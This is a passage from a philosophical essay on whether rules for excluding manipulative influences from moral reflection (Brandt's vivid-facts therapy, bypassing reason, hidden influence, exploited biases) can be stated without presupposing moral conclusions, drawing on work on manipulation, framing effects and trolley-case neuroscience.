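A fact can't change a person's desires until she represents it to herself in words, pictures or numbers. Velleman's objection concerns whether any way of representing it is neutral. Someone who learns that a slaughterhouse kills a thousand pigs a day could picture one pig's last minute, a thousand carcasses on hooks, or a row in a table of agricultural output. All three are accurate, but they will probably affect her appetite differently. Psychologists find something similar in framing experiments, where people choose differently between the same options when the wording changes.

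We can't tell from Brandt's instruction to be "ideally vivid" which of the pictures to use. If it means "as vivid as possible", we should use the close-up, but this favors whichever side of a dispute has facts that are easier to picture. One drowning child is easier to imagine than a small rise in everyone's taxes. If it means "as vivid as the fact deserves", we need to know how much the fact matters, and the reasoning is circular again.

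Sennett makes the same point using examples from therapy. Vividness, repetition and good timing are not themselves facts or logic. Some of the therapies Brandt drew on combine information with relaxation or hypnosis, and psychologists suspect that they work because a relaxed mind is more receptive. Brandt keeps the repetition but drops the relaxation. Sennett concedes that repetition may be less objectionable, since it doesn't seem to depend on anyone's prior values, but he finds no argument in Brandt for treating the two differently.

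Loeb (1995) also objects that the manner of presentation affects the result, and he blames the causal form of theories like Brandt's, which appeal to what information would *cause* a person to want. A fact can cause a change without being a reason for it. Someone who needs her appendix out might watch a close-up film of the operation every evening for a week and lose all desire to have it. She has learned nothing that counts against the operation. But saying so relies on a view about which facts count against what, and Brandt's procedure was supposed to work without one.

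Sennett adds that drugs, conditioning and psychoanalysis can change desires too. So the fact that information can change a desire doesn't show that the function of desires is to respond to information. Beliefs are different, because we have an account of why evidence should govern them and a blow to the head should not.

### How much information is enough

Brandt's rule is one of the full-information theories, which hold roughly that a person's good is what she would want if she were fully informed. Peter Railton, whose version Loeb quotes, asks what someone would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances and made no errors of reasoning, so the informed self acts as an adviser to the ordinary self.

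Brandt requires only established facts (Murphy 1999), and for that reason Rosati (1995) says that his account isn't quite a full-information account. The restriction makes the therapy something a person could attempt. But in *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of this debate on the forum LessWrong, gwern quotes Loeb's complaint that limiting a person to the science of her day makes her good implausibly relative. For example, if the best science of his century held that pigs feel nothing, a man could complete the therapy and still have a desire to eat pork that counts as rational.

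Removing the limit creates other difficulties, two of which Norlin (1995) describes in a review of Rosati's paper. A tactless woman's adviser needs empathy to understand how much the woman's blunt remarks hurt her friends, but the woman lacks that empathy and may not care what someone who has it would advise. The adviser also has to compare lives that only very different people could appreciate. Someone who could fully enter into both a life of sympathetic attention and a life of resolute obtuseness would need to be so changeable that there might be nobody left to prefer one of them. The altruist with the egoist novel faces nearly the same problem. To know what egoism is like from the inside, she may have to become an egoist for a while, and she would then be comparing the two lives as an egoist.

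David Sobel raised a related problem in 1994. If an adviser samples the lives one after another, each life may change how the next one strikes her. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she still has to put the results together. Gwern answers that Sobel demands an adviser who never errs, and that no moral method could meet this demand. Norlin suggests asking only for what a person is capable of knowing, which Rosati might accept. Both replies seem reasonable as defences of informed desire. But they don't help much with an exclusion rule, because somebody has to decide what to leave out once the information is incomplete.

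Fumagalli (2025) defends the modest approach in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. He drops the requirement of complete information and argues that a person's welfare can consist in satisfying preferences that are accurately but incompletely informed. How much information is enough may vary with the person and the choice. He reports an objection by the economists Ben McQuillin and Robert Sugden that "complete information" is an "inescapably normative" notion. This objection seems to apply at least as strongly to "enough information". Fumagalli also mentions that the economist John Harsanyi wanted to exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice outright. That gives more agreeable results than Brandt's rule does, but only by settling some of the moral questions in advance.

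### Choosing and ordering true arguments

Even someone who had all the relevant facts could not think about them all at once. Piper reports that Brandt admitted we can't get everything "adequately, or even equally, before the mind at the same time", and that he wrote that we should do our best and accept that we fall short of ideal rationality. So a person has to consider the facts in some order.

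A small model shows why that matters. Suppose a person's support for a view is a number *s* between 0 and 1, and that it starts at 0.5. Argument P favours the view and closes 60% of the gap between her support and 1. Argument Q opposes it and removes 60% of whatever support she has. Both consist entirely of true statements and valid steps. In symbols:

*P: s becomes 0.4s + 0.6*

*Q: s becomes 0.4s*

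If she hears P and then Q, her support rises to 0.8 and then falls to 0.32. If she hears Q and then P, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.68. She ends up on opposite sides of the question depending on the order in which she hears the same two arguments.

Brandt's therapy relies on repetition, so perhaps she should go through the pair again. One round turns *s* into 0.16*s* + 0.24 if P comes first and 0.16*s* + 0.6 if Q does.

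| Rounds completed | P then Q | Q then P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 0.291 | 0.709 |
| 3 | 0.287 | 0.713 |
| Limit | 0.286 | 0.714 |

Repetition makes things slightly worse. The limits are 0.24/0.84 and 0.6/0.84, or about 0.29 and 0.71, which are further apart than the results of the first round. They don't depend on her original opinion, so someone who started at 0.9 and repeatedly heard P then Q would soon be at about 0.29. They still depend on which argument comes last in each round, even though her view will look stable if she checks it at the end of each one.

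The numbers are invented, and not every way of changing one's mind works like this. Suppose she treated P as evidence that multiplies the odds in favour of the view by four, and Q as evidence that divides them by four. Hearing only P would still take her to 0.8, and hearing only Q to 0.2, but hearing both in either order would return her to 0.5. A defender of Brandt might say that she *ought* to reason this way, and that anyone who doesn't breaks a rule of logic. That may be right for questions of fact, where there is a truth for the evidence to support. But Brandt counts a desire as rational because of how it actually responds. If a person's desires respond as in the table, Brandt must count both results as rational and has no ground for choosing between them.

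She could accept only a view that she would reach whatever order she heard the arguments in. With two arguments this is easy to check, and in the example no view meets the requirement. With ten arguments there are 3,628,800 orders, so checking is much harder. In any case, the requirement would be a further norm about how to inquire, and it doesn't follow from "facts and logic".

Choosing which arguments a person hears is a cruder way to steer her than choosing their order. If a second argument works just as P does, a person who hears both but never Q goes from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.92. Brandt can object that she hasn't finished, because his procedure calls for every item that would affect her desires. He is right, but on a question like assisted dying one could always mention more true and moving things, and whoever helps her reflect will choose among them. Someone who selects and orders true arguments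 can therefore steer the result without breaking the rule.

### The rule applied

The rule works best on the slaughterhouse documentary. It excludes the mournful music, which induces feeling artificially, but allows the footage, which vividly represents facts, along with any distress the footage itself causes. A butcher and a vegan could agree to remove the music and still disagree about the footage. The vegan might want close-ups, because the therapy calls for vividness, while the butcher might want equal time for the families who depend on the plant for their living. Both requests are consistent with the rule, so choosing between them requires some view of how much a pig's fear matters compared with a wage.

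Whether the rule excludes the egoist novel depends on which part of the rule one applies. A strict reader would exclude the novel because its plot is made up and so contributes no established facts. She would have to exclude *Uncle Tom's Cabin* for the same reason, so the strict reading is at least even-handed. She could still consider anything true that the novel conveys, such as how resentful some self-sacrificing people become, if it were put in plain prose. If that converted her to egoism, the rule would accept the conversion. But the rule also requires the plain prose to be ideally vivid, and a novel may well be the most vivid way to show what it is like to live as an egoist. The strict reading isn't circular, since an altruist and an egoist could both apply it. It does assume that we can learn nothing about value from stories that we couldn't learn from a list of facts, and many readers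 of novels would deny that.

If only facts and logic are admitted, the speaker who can argue either side of assisted dying can no longer use his reputation, his stirring voice or the words "murder" and "right", but he may keep most of his power to persuade. On Monday he describes patients who asked to die and later changed their minds, and doctors who misjudged how long someone had left. On Tuesday he describes pain that no drug relieved. Everything he says on both days is true. Even if he has to present both sets of facts each time, he can still choose their order. If he ends with the doctors' mistakes on Monday and the pain on Tuesday, an audience that starts at 0.5 and responds like the person in the table will leave at 0.32 on Monday and 0.68 on Tuesday.

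## Excluding influence that bypasses reason

Brandt's rule restricts what a person may hear, but a speaker who says only true things can obey it and still steer his audience. Another kind of rule concerns how an influence works on the person. An influence bypasses reason when it produces a belief, desire or action without engaging the person's capacity to deliberate. A rule against bypassing sets aside any view acquired that way, whatever its content.

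Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, traces the idea behind the rule back at least to Plato's contrast between dialectic and rhetoric. According to Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, the dominant view among philosophers is that manipulators always bypass or subvert their targets' rational capacities. Subverting those capacities means engaging them but making them work badly, which we can't identify without a standard of good reasoning. To identify bypassing, we apparently need to know only whether the person was reasoning at all, so bypassing looks like the better place to find a criterion that isn't circular.

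### Literal bypassing

Subliminal advertising, hypnosis and conditioning would be clear cases of bypassing reason if they worked as people imagine, because they give the target nothing to think over. In 1957 a market researcher named James Vicary claimed to have raised a cinema's sales of food and drink by flashing "Drink Coca Cola" and "Hungry? Eat popcorn" on the screen for a thirtieth of a second at a time during the film *Picnic*. The philosopher Eric Cave says in *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* that the study was a hoax, that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States banned subliminal advertising anyway, and that research on subliminal messages has had mixed results. Popular accounts of hypnosis and conditioning probably exaggerate their power too.

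Cave defines bypassing another person's rationality as changing her motives in a way that prevents her from changing them in response to beliefs that, if true, would give her reasons for the change. His main example is Ross Jeffries, a pickup artist in Neil Strauss's book *The Game*. Jeffries asks a waitress questions that bring back old feelings of attraction, then uses gestures and touches to attach those feelings to himself. He doesn't try to give her any belief. Cave has also written about appeals to unconscious motives. In a case of his that Gorin retells, someone who has grudgingly agreed to see a play triggers a companion's compulsion to check the stove when they are halfway to the theatre, so they miss the opening.

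A rule against literal bypassing deals well with brainwashing. Gorin borrows an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a dean wants a lecturer, Beth, to work harder and hires psychologists to implant the necessary values in her. We can see that Beth's reasoning had no part in the change without deciding how hard lecturers should work. In the same way, the rule excludes the converts of two captors with opposite doctrines without anyone needing to know which doctrine is right, which Brandt's rule couldn't reliably do.

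But the rule excludes almost no arguments. Cave says that giving someone false beliefs is not bypassing, and neither is getting her to give a consideration much more weight than it deserves. He chose this narrow sense because a broad one would condemn much ordinary behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation points out that none of the tactics Irving might try on Tonya completely bypasses her deliberation. A speaker who invents a statistic about assisted dying doesn't bypass his audience's reasoning either. Even real indoctrination may be a mixed case. Cave lists sleep deprivation and separation from friends among the bypassing techniques of some religious recruiters, but a recruiter who keeps people awake presumably also talks to them.

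The criterion may depend on moral assumptions, because Cave's definition mentions beliefs that would give a person reasons, and people disagree about reasons. Suppose a woman loses her taste for pork because she comes to believe that pigs are afraid when they die. A vegan thinks this belief, if true, gives her a reason to stop eating pork. A butcher who thinks a pig's fear doesn't matter could say that it gives her none, and that the change therefore bypassed her reason. We can avoid this dispute by asking only whether she *took* the pigs' fear to be a reason, which is a question about her psychology.

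On that reading, the criterion assumes little more than that a moral view should rest on something its holder regards as a reason. If a girl's parents gave her sweets whenever she shared her toys, she may have become generous without ever thinking of a reason to be generous. Applied strictly, even this criterion would exclude her generosity along with the contempt that a boy learned for the people across the river.

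### Hidden influence

Many troubling influences leave a person's reasoning running but keep something from it. In 1981 the political theorist Alan Ware observed that allegations of manipulation were commonplace in politics, although hardly anyone had studied the concept. The account in Ware's *The Concept of Manipulation* has four conditions, which Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, sets out. For A to have manipulated B:

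1. A must have changed B's tastes, values or choices, or B's reasons for them.
2. A must have restricted B's alternatives, or structured them, for example by withholding information, so as to make the choice A wants more likely.
3. B must not know or understand how A is affecting her choices.
4. People would normally hold someone in A's position morally responsible for the results.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more simply, as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* applies the idea to information technology that covertly exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions.

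Ware's condition about moral responsibility doesn't make his criterion circular for most purposes, because an altruist and an egoist can agree about who is responsible for a piece of propaganda. The condition also concerns whom people *normally* hold responsible, which we could find out by asking them.

The hidden-influence criterion covers subliminal messages, misdirection and many uses of framing. It also gives a reflecting person good reason to worry, since she can't examine an influence she hasn't noticed.

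The usual objection is that guilt trips and nagging are done openly. A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. Noggle discusses the Daisy advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election. It showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, while a voice insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. People often cite the advertisement as a model of political manipulation, yet its appeal to fear was hardly covert.

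Defenders of the criterion can reply that open pressure isn't manipulation. If the parents can't resist the nagging, their son has coerced them, and if they can resist but give in, he has persuaded them with a bad reason. This may be an acceptable way to use the word "manipulation", but it doesn't help with moral reflection. Suppose a mother sighs every time her son eats meat, and after a year he decides that eating meat is wrong. He knows exactly what she was doing, so a rule against hidden influence wouldn't exclude his conviction, even though it may be due more to the sighing than to anything about animals.

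The rule is also odd to apply, because once a person notices an influence, it is no longer hidden from her. Blumenthal-Barby (2012) gives two examples in *Between Reason and Coercion*. A driver hears that 86% of people wear seat belts and puts hers on without realizing that the figure has affected her. An employee feels pressure to get a flu shot because her boss has announced a day for wearing "I got my flu shot" stickers. Blumenthal-Barby says that the seat-belt figure bypasses reason and the stickers counter it, and the difference is that the employee notices the pressure. If someone told the driver how the figure was affecting her, it would no longer count as bypassing reason, though she might still buckle up.

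The rule works better as an instruction to look for hidden influences and reconsider the views they produced. It can't sensibly require anyone to delete all those views, since nobody is aware of everything that shaped their conscience. As Blumenthal-Barby reports, the philosopher Sarah Buss points out that we regard people as governing themselves even though their past and surroundings constantly influence them. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, likewise argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. An altruist and an egoist could both accept the instruction to reconsider, because it is a procedural norm that favours neither, but it doesn't determine what either should conclude.

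### Non-rational influence

A still wider criterion would exclude every influence that isn't rational, hidden or not. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". "Perverts" implies that there is a proper way to do these things, which we would need to identify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a more definite reading, that manipulation introduces non-rational influences into deliberation. This reading counts both the sighing mother and the Daisy advertisement as manipulative.

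The bypass view also covers many things that hardly anyone would call manipulation. Cohen calls it "hugely overinclusive" and gives the examples of smiling at a clerk and letting other people see that we are suffering. He thinks the problem extends to language itself. "Go on, do as you said!" can be a command, a plea or a cynical remark, and listeners can tell which only from how the speaker says it. If everything in speech that isn't a reason counts as manipulation, then all speech is manipulative.

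The exclusion rule would also bar graphic health warnings and many appeals to the Golden Rule, the principle of treating others as you would want them to treat you. A woman who asks her brother how he would like a hook through his lip wants him to imagine being the fish, but she tells him nothing new about fishing. Excluding her question would exclude one of the oldest forms of moral argument and favor people whose views don't depend on sympathy, such as egoists.

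Some definitions try to avoid this by adding a qualification. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) proposes that manipulation is influence that doesn't *respect* its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. But respect is a moral idea, and two people may disagree about whether the slaughterhouse documentary respects its viewers. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has suggested that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't *sufficiently* engage that capacity. Cohen objects that what counts as sufficient depends on prevailing norms. We could discover those norms by observation, so the criterion would have some content. But people in a town that depends on its abattoir may see nothing wrong with a smiling pig on the butcher's sign and consider the documentary manipulative.

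### The dilemma about emotional appeals

An obvious repair is to stop treating emotion as the opposite of reason. A hiker's fear of a bear is a sensible response to it, and a brother's sympathy for the fish may be sensible too. If emotions can be rational, appealing to the Golden Rule becomes a form of rational persuasion.

The repair lets in too much unless we can say which emotional appeals are legitimate. The natural test is whether the emotion fits its object. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, deciding which appeals to emotion are manipulative is close to the question that the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to answer. A rule against bypassing reason excludes the Golden Rule if emotions are non-rational, and can't be applied without a further standard if they can be rational.

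This problem is more serious for some emotions than for others. Whether voters in 1964 were right to fear a nuclear war under Goldwater depended largely on how likely one was, and people could argue about that without settling any moral question. But the butcher and the vegan disagree about whether guilt about pork chops is misplaced even when they agree on the facts. The same goes for compassion for a pig and admiration for an egoist hero. A reflecting person most needs the rule to sort these emotions.

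Blumenthal-Barby tries to keep description and evaluation apart. She replaces the word "manipulation" with "reason-bypassing" and "reason-countering" influence, and concedes that emotions don't always lead people away from what their reasoning supports. She thinks these categories alone can't determine whether an influence is permissible. That seems right, and it allows people with opposed moral views to agree on the labels. But anyone who uses her labels to exclude influences from moral reflection still has to decide which of the labelled influences to exclude.

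### Which capacities count as reason

Gorin argues that manipulation needn't bypass reason. In his example, Jones, a presidential candidate, needs the votes of religious conservatives. He regularly quotes Scripture at public appearances, although he is very sceptical about God and Scripture. Voters infer that he is like them and vote for him. Jones has plausibly manipulated them, yet his plan depends on their ability to reason, since he wouldn't quote Scripture if he thought they couldn't draw the inference.

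The Jones case is a problem for both the widest and the narrowest criteria, because a candidate's values are a good kind of reason to vote for him. The hidden-influence criterion handles the case better, since Jones conceals his disbelief. A simple rule against false beliefs would also work, because the voters are mistaken about Jones.

A defender of the bypassing criterion might stop claiming that it catches all manipulation and argue only that it is not circular. The suspicion was that "reason" means "reasoning well", and that reasoning well about morality means reaching the right moral views. The best reply is that we can describe the capacities for reasoning in purely psychological terms. Gorin himself provides a suitable list, which he considers relatively uncontroversial. People with rational capacities can revise their beliefs in line with basic logic, evaluate options by their own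 beliefs and values, adjust those beliefs and values in light of new information, and act on their judgments about what they have most reason to do.

The list doesn't require those judgments to be correct. A psychologist could test whether a recruit who has gone three nights without sleep can still spot a contradiction or change a plan when the facts change, without knowing which sect had recruited him. An altruist and an egoist should both accept her results. So the reply avoids circularity, but it doesn't cover Jones's voters, who have all these capacities and use them.

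The harder question is why the list includes these capacities but not others, such as empathy and disgust. If the rule excludes whatever doesn't work through a listed capacity, it excludes arguments that work through empathy.

Empathy includes the ability to tell what someone else is feeling. Con men need this ability as much as nurses do, and an egoist has no reason to object to counting it as part of reason. Empathy also includes being moved by what the other person feels. An egoist could fairly object if we counted this as part of reason, while an altruist could object if we didn't, because she thinks someone unmoved by suffering has missed something. Neither can settle the dispute by appealing to a neutral description of the mind, since psychologists can establish that people have this disposition but not whether moral reflection should rely on it.

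Disgust raises the same difficulty, though different people defend it. A man who is revolted by the sale of human organs may think his revulsion is evidence that the sale is wrong, while his neighbour thinks he is only squeamish. Checking how often disgust has been right in the past wouldn't settle the matter, because we would need to know the correct moral answers already. Even one person may be inconsistent, trusting her own disgust at a slaughterhouse but dismissing other people's disgust at two men kissing.

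Choosing which capacities to list is therefore partly a moral choice, though not for every capacity. Altruists and egoists both have reason to list logic, because nobody can defend a moral view for long without being able to notice contradictions. One could list only capacities that people with opposing moral views have reason to include, and change the rule so that it excludes an influence only if it worked by *disabling* a listed capacity. Empathy and disgust could then move a person as long as she was still able to reason about what she felt.

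This modest rule seems to avoid the circle, but it excludes little beyond hypnosis, exhaustion and panic. Gorin describes officials who frighten the public through a compliant media and then push through a security bill that increases their own power. The rule applies if people are too frightened to follow what the bill would do, but not if they understand it and care more about safety than before. Gorin says that fearful citizens are likely to give safety disproportionate weight, but to agree with him we need a view about how much weight safety deserves.

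### The three cases

The criteria give quite different results for the novel, the speaker and the documentary.

| | Literal bypassing | Hidden influence | Any non-rational influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egoist novel | Allowed | Reconsider after noticing the author's techniques | Excluded, with most other fiction |
| Speaker on assisted dying | Allowed | Reconsider after learning that he can argue either side | Voice and moving delivery excluded, bare arguments allowed |
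| Slaughterhouse documentary | Footage allowed, music doubtful | Reconsider after noticing the effect of the music | Music excluded, along with distress at the footage |

The altruist reads the novel, thinks about it and finds egoism more attractive than she expected, so her reasoning was engaged throughout. But she may not have noticed that all the egoists in the book are brave and witty while the altruists whine. If a critic points this out and she rereads the book, she will be aware of the influence. She might then return to altruism, or she might decide that the portraits are fair. If we ask whether her admiration for the hero is fitting, we must again ask whether egoism is a mistake.

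Disclosure does more good when it is about the speaker. Someone could tell Monday's audience that the speaker can argue the other side on Tuesday, and let them hear both speeches. People on either side of the assisted dying debate could accept this remedy, and it would probably make listeners less likely to mistake the speaker's skill for the strength of his case. They would still have to weigh pain that no drug relieves against the risk of a doctor's mistake.

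An experiment could help show whether the documentary's music bypasses reason. Researchers could show the film with music to one group and without it to another. If more people in the group with music gave up meat, but could give no reasons that the other group lacked, the music probably changed some minds without engaging their reasoning. A butcher and a vegan could run this experiment together and agree on the result. The butcher would then want to discard the extra conversions. The vegan could answer that the people who watched without music knew what happens to pigs only in the way that Denny knew what his $10,000 could do.

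## Excluding arguments that exploit biases or supply bad reasons

A person can respond to an argument by reasoning and still reason badly. Jones's voters drew a sensible inference from his quotations of Scripture, and some of the frightened citizens who supported the security bill understood what it would do. If something went wrong in these cases, it was that people reasoned badly. A rule could therefore set aside any view that an influence produced by making a person reason badly, perhaps by exploiting a bias or passing off a bad reason as a good one. Applying this rule requires a standard for what counts as an error in reasoning.

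### Moving the levers

In a 1996 paper, Robert Noggle compared a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that a manipulator can operate. Werner (2024) explains in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the situation. Desires should follow the person's own beliefs about what she has reason to do. Emotions should draw her attention to what matters most. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from its ideal setting.

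This account handles emotional appeals much better than a rule against bypassing reason does. Noggle imagines someone describing starving children in Rwanda vividly, so that a listener feels sad enough to give the children's suffering its proper weight. He calls this non-rational counselling. It isn't manipulation, because it moves the listener towards the ideal. The same goes for helping Denny imagine the lives his $10,000 could save.

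In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill compares two cases in which a father makes his daughter Janice feel guilty. In the first, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, and her father thinks she should save her money. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In the second, Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and her father spends the weekend telling her that this was wrong, until she feels so guilty that she pays it back. Only the first case seems manipulative. Barnhill explains that this is because the father thinks Janice's guilt is excessive in the first case and appropriate in the second.

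But we now have to know the ideal setting before we can call anything manipulation, and some of Noggle's ideals are easier to apply than others. The butcher and the vegan can agree that a belief is false, as with the soy chops. They can also agree that a woman's desires conflict with her beliefs about what she has reason to do, since she can tell them what she believes. They can't agree, though, on how sad she should be about the pig. Even the ideal for beliefs is hard for them to apply, because it requires relevance as well as truth, and they disagree about whether a pig's fear is relevant to what she has for supper.

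### Bad reasons

Other philosophers describe the error as one about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several of their accounts. Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, knowing they are bad. Barnhill objects that this is too narrow. Someone who bakes cookies before showing a house hopes the smell will help sell it, but he doesn't offer buyers any reason. Jason Hanna's 2015 account covers this case, since he counts nonrational influence as manipulation if it makes the target's deliberation worse.

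In 2018 Moti Gorin proposed that manipulation is a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Jones fits this description because he quotes Scripture to win votes, and would presumably have quoted something else if that had won more. Massimo Renzo, writing in 2025, holds that a manipulator interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. On this view manipulators use people's ability to reason, as Jones did.

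As the encyclopedia points out, these accounts are hard to evaluate until someone specifies which kind of reasons is meant, since reasons can be moral, self-interested or of several other kinds. Suppose the egoist novel makes the altruist much quicker to notice what is good for her and slower to notice what is good for other people. An egoist will say that she has become better at responding to her reasons, while an altruist will say that she has become worse.

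One clause in Barnhill's definition bears directly on the novel. Under her 2014 version, leading someone into a faulty belief, desire or emotion is manipulation only if faults of that kind usually don't serve that person's interests, or probably won't on this occasion. She added the clause because of cases like one she invented, in which Karl Rove, the political adviser, tells President George W. Bush that decisions that look tough will get him re-elected. Bush then approves torture and invades a country. He is far more self-interested than he ought to be, but it seems to Barnhill that Rove has only given him advice.

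That may well be how people use the word "manipulation", but as an exclusion rule the definition would favour egoists. It would usually allow a novel that made its readers too selfish, but treat one that made them too self-sacrificing as suspect. An altruist would ask why the rule should be more lenient towards errors that benefit the person who makes them. This is no objection to Barnhill's analysis, since she was analysing an ordinary concept and never proposed her definition as a way to decide between moral views.

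Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) offers a broader account, the Mistake Account, on which all ordinary manipulation works by inducing mistakes. Trickery gives people faulty beliefs or emotions, while pressure gets them to act akratically, or against their own better judgment. For example, parents may buy their teenager a phone to stop his nagging even though they still think they shouldn't.

Akrasia is a mistake by the target's own standards, so an outsider can identify it without any moral premises by asking the parents what they think. According to the encyclopedia, Shlomo Cohen questions whether manipulative pressure always works by causing akrasia. Even if it does, this test seldom helps with moral reflection, where the worry is about influences that change the person's judgment. When the son whose mother sighed at him for a year refuses the roast, he isn't acting against his better judgment,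 because he now thinks eating meat is wrong. To say he has made a mistake, we need some standard other than his current opinion, and Werner notes that the Mistake Account seems to leave open whose perspective to use.

People can easily fill such a gap with their own conclusions. The encyclopedia reports a complaint by Sarah Skwire about *Phishing for Phools*, a book in which the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller describe sales practices they consider manipulative. Skwire suspects that they thought poorer consumers' purchases were irrational and inferred that somebody must have manipulated those consumers. Whether or not this is fair to the book, an altruist could similarly infer that a friend who has become an egoist must have been manipulated.

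### An error that logic can show

Some errors leave much less room for this. The best-known example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981). They asked people to imagine that a disease would kill 600 people unless the authorities acted, and to choose between two programmes. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another read them described as deaths.

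| | Lives saved | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain option | 200 people will be saved | 400 people will die |
| Gamble | 1/3 chance that 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 will |
| Share choosing the certain option | 72% | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so both groups had the same certain option and the same gamble, which saves 200 people on average. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the participants (72% minus 22%) would have taken the certain option under one wording and the gamble under the other. We don't need a view about how to ration medicine to see that the wording changed many people's choices.

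But this doesn't tell us which choice is right. One person may think it reckless to gamble with 200 lives she could certainly save, and take the certain option under both wordings. Another may be unwilling to give up on 400 people while there is a chance of saving everybody, and gamble under both, which is also consistent. Under an exclusion rule based on consistency, we would set aside a choice that depends on the wording, show the person both descriptions and let her choose again. She would then have to decide on moral grounds.

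The effect replicates, though it seems smaller than it first appeared. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the same effect at about half its original size.

Psychologists still disagree about what the effect means. David Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, found that most people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved". On that reading, the certain option is better when the question is about lives saved, so people who switch aren't contradicting themselves. When Mandel specified that the numbers were exact, the effect vanished. Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin (2016), in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation*, reported that it persisted after they removed the ambiguity. So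 even in this case, we can't call people inconsistent until we know that the two descriptions mean the same to them. But that is a question about language, so an altruist and an egoist can investigate it together.

Most pairs of descriptions in moral arguments are not equivalent in this way. "The doctor gave her a lethal injection" and "the doctor turned off her ventilator" describe different acts, even if the patient wanted to die and does die in both cases. Someone who approves of one and not the other isn't contradicting herself. To show that she is mistaken, we would have to show that the difference between the acts doesn't matter morally.

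### What makes a moral response a bias

*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful failures to act. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (1990) described a disease that would kill ten in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but kill some children. If only the number of deaths matters, a parent should accept any vaccine that kills fewer than ten in 10,000. Many participants refused vaccines with death rates well below that.

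The word "bias" implies that these people made a mistake, which they did if killing a child is no worse than letting one die. But many moral philosophers think killing is worse, other things being equal, and most legal systems treat it as worse. The experiment shows that people care whether a death results from what they do or from what they fail to do, but it can't show that they are wrong to care. Excluding arguments that exploit omission bias from a debate on assisted dying would exclude one side's central claim, that a doctor may let a patient die but may not kill her.

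The same problem arises with the identifiable-victim effect, the tendency to help one particular person more readily than a larger number known only as a statistic. In *Sympathy and Callousness*, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) gave people a chance to donate to a charity fighting hunger in Africa. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave about twice as much as those who read figures about millions of people in need. The finding may not be robust, since Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023) found no such effect in a large replication, *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*.

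If the effect is real, a utilitarian will call it a bias because Rokia's hunger is no worse than anybody else's. Someone who thinks that we owe more to people we have encountered may see it as decent. Even people who agree that it is a bias can disagree about whether to correct it by caring less about Rokia or more about the others. When Small and colleagues taught some participants about the effect, these people gave less to Rokia and no more to the statistical victims, which a charity would be unlikely to consider an improvement.

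Disgust is more complicated, because it has different sources. Psychologists have tested whether a foul smell or a dirty desk makes people judge unrelated behaviour more harshly. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) reviewed this work in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* and found a small average effect that may disappear after adjusting for unpublished studies. If the effect exists, it is clearly a bias, since nobody believes that the smell of an overflowing bin has any bearing on whether cousins may marry. But the claim that the smell is irrelevant is still a moral premise, and we can rely on it only because both sides of any dispute about cousins accept it. When a viewer is disgusted by the slaughterhouse itself, the butcher and the vegan don't share a premise about whether that disgust is relevant.

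Calling a moral response a bias involves a psychological claim, that the response depends on a certain feature, and a moral claim, that the feature doesn't matter. Experiments can support the psychological claim.

### Berker and Greene

Philosophers argued about these two claims after the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene began scanning people's brains while they considered imaginary emergencies. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you pull a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. In another, you can save the five only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people would pull the switch but wouldn't push the man. Greene found that the thought of pushing produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion.

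In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Greene (2008) used such findings to argue against deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they have the best consequences. Peter Singer (2005) had made a similar argument in *Ethics and Intuitions*. He suggested that we recoil from pushing because our ancestors could only harm one another at close quarters, and he thought it morally irrelevant whether a way of killing was available a million years ago. Both thought we should give the reaction little weight and judge by consequences.

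Selim Berker (2009) replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*. His reconstruction of the most promising version of their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The emotional reactions behind deontological judgments respond to how "up close and personal" a harm is.
2. How up close and personal a harm is doesn't matter morally.
3. So these reactions respond to something that doesn't matter morally, and we should give the judgments no weight.

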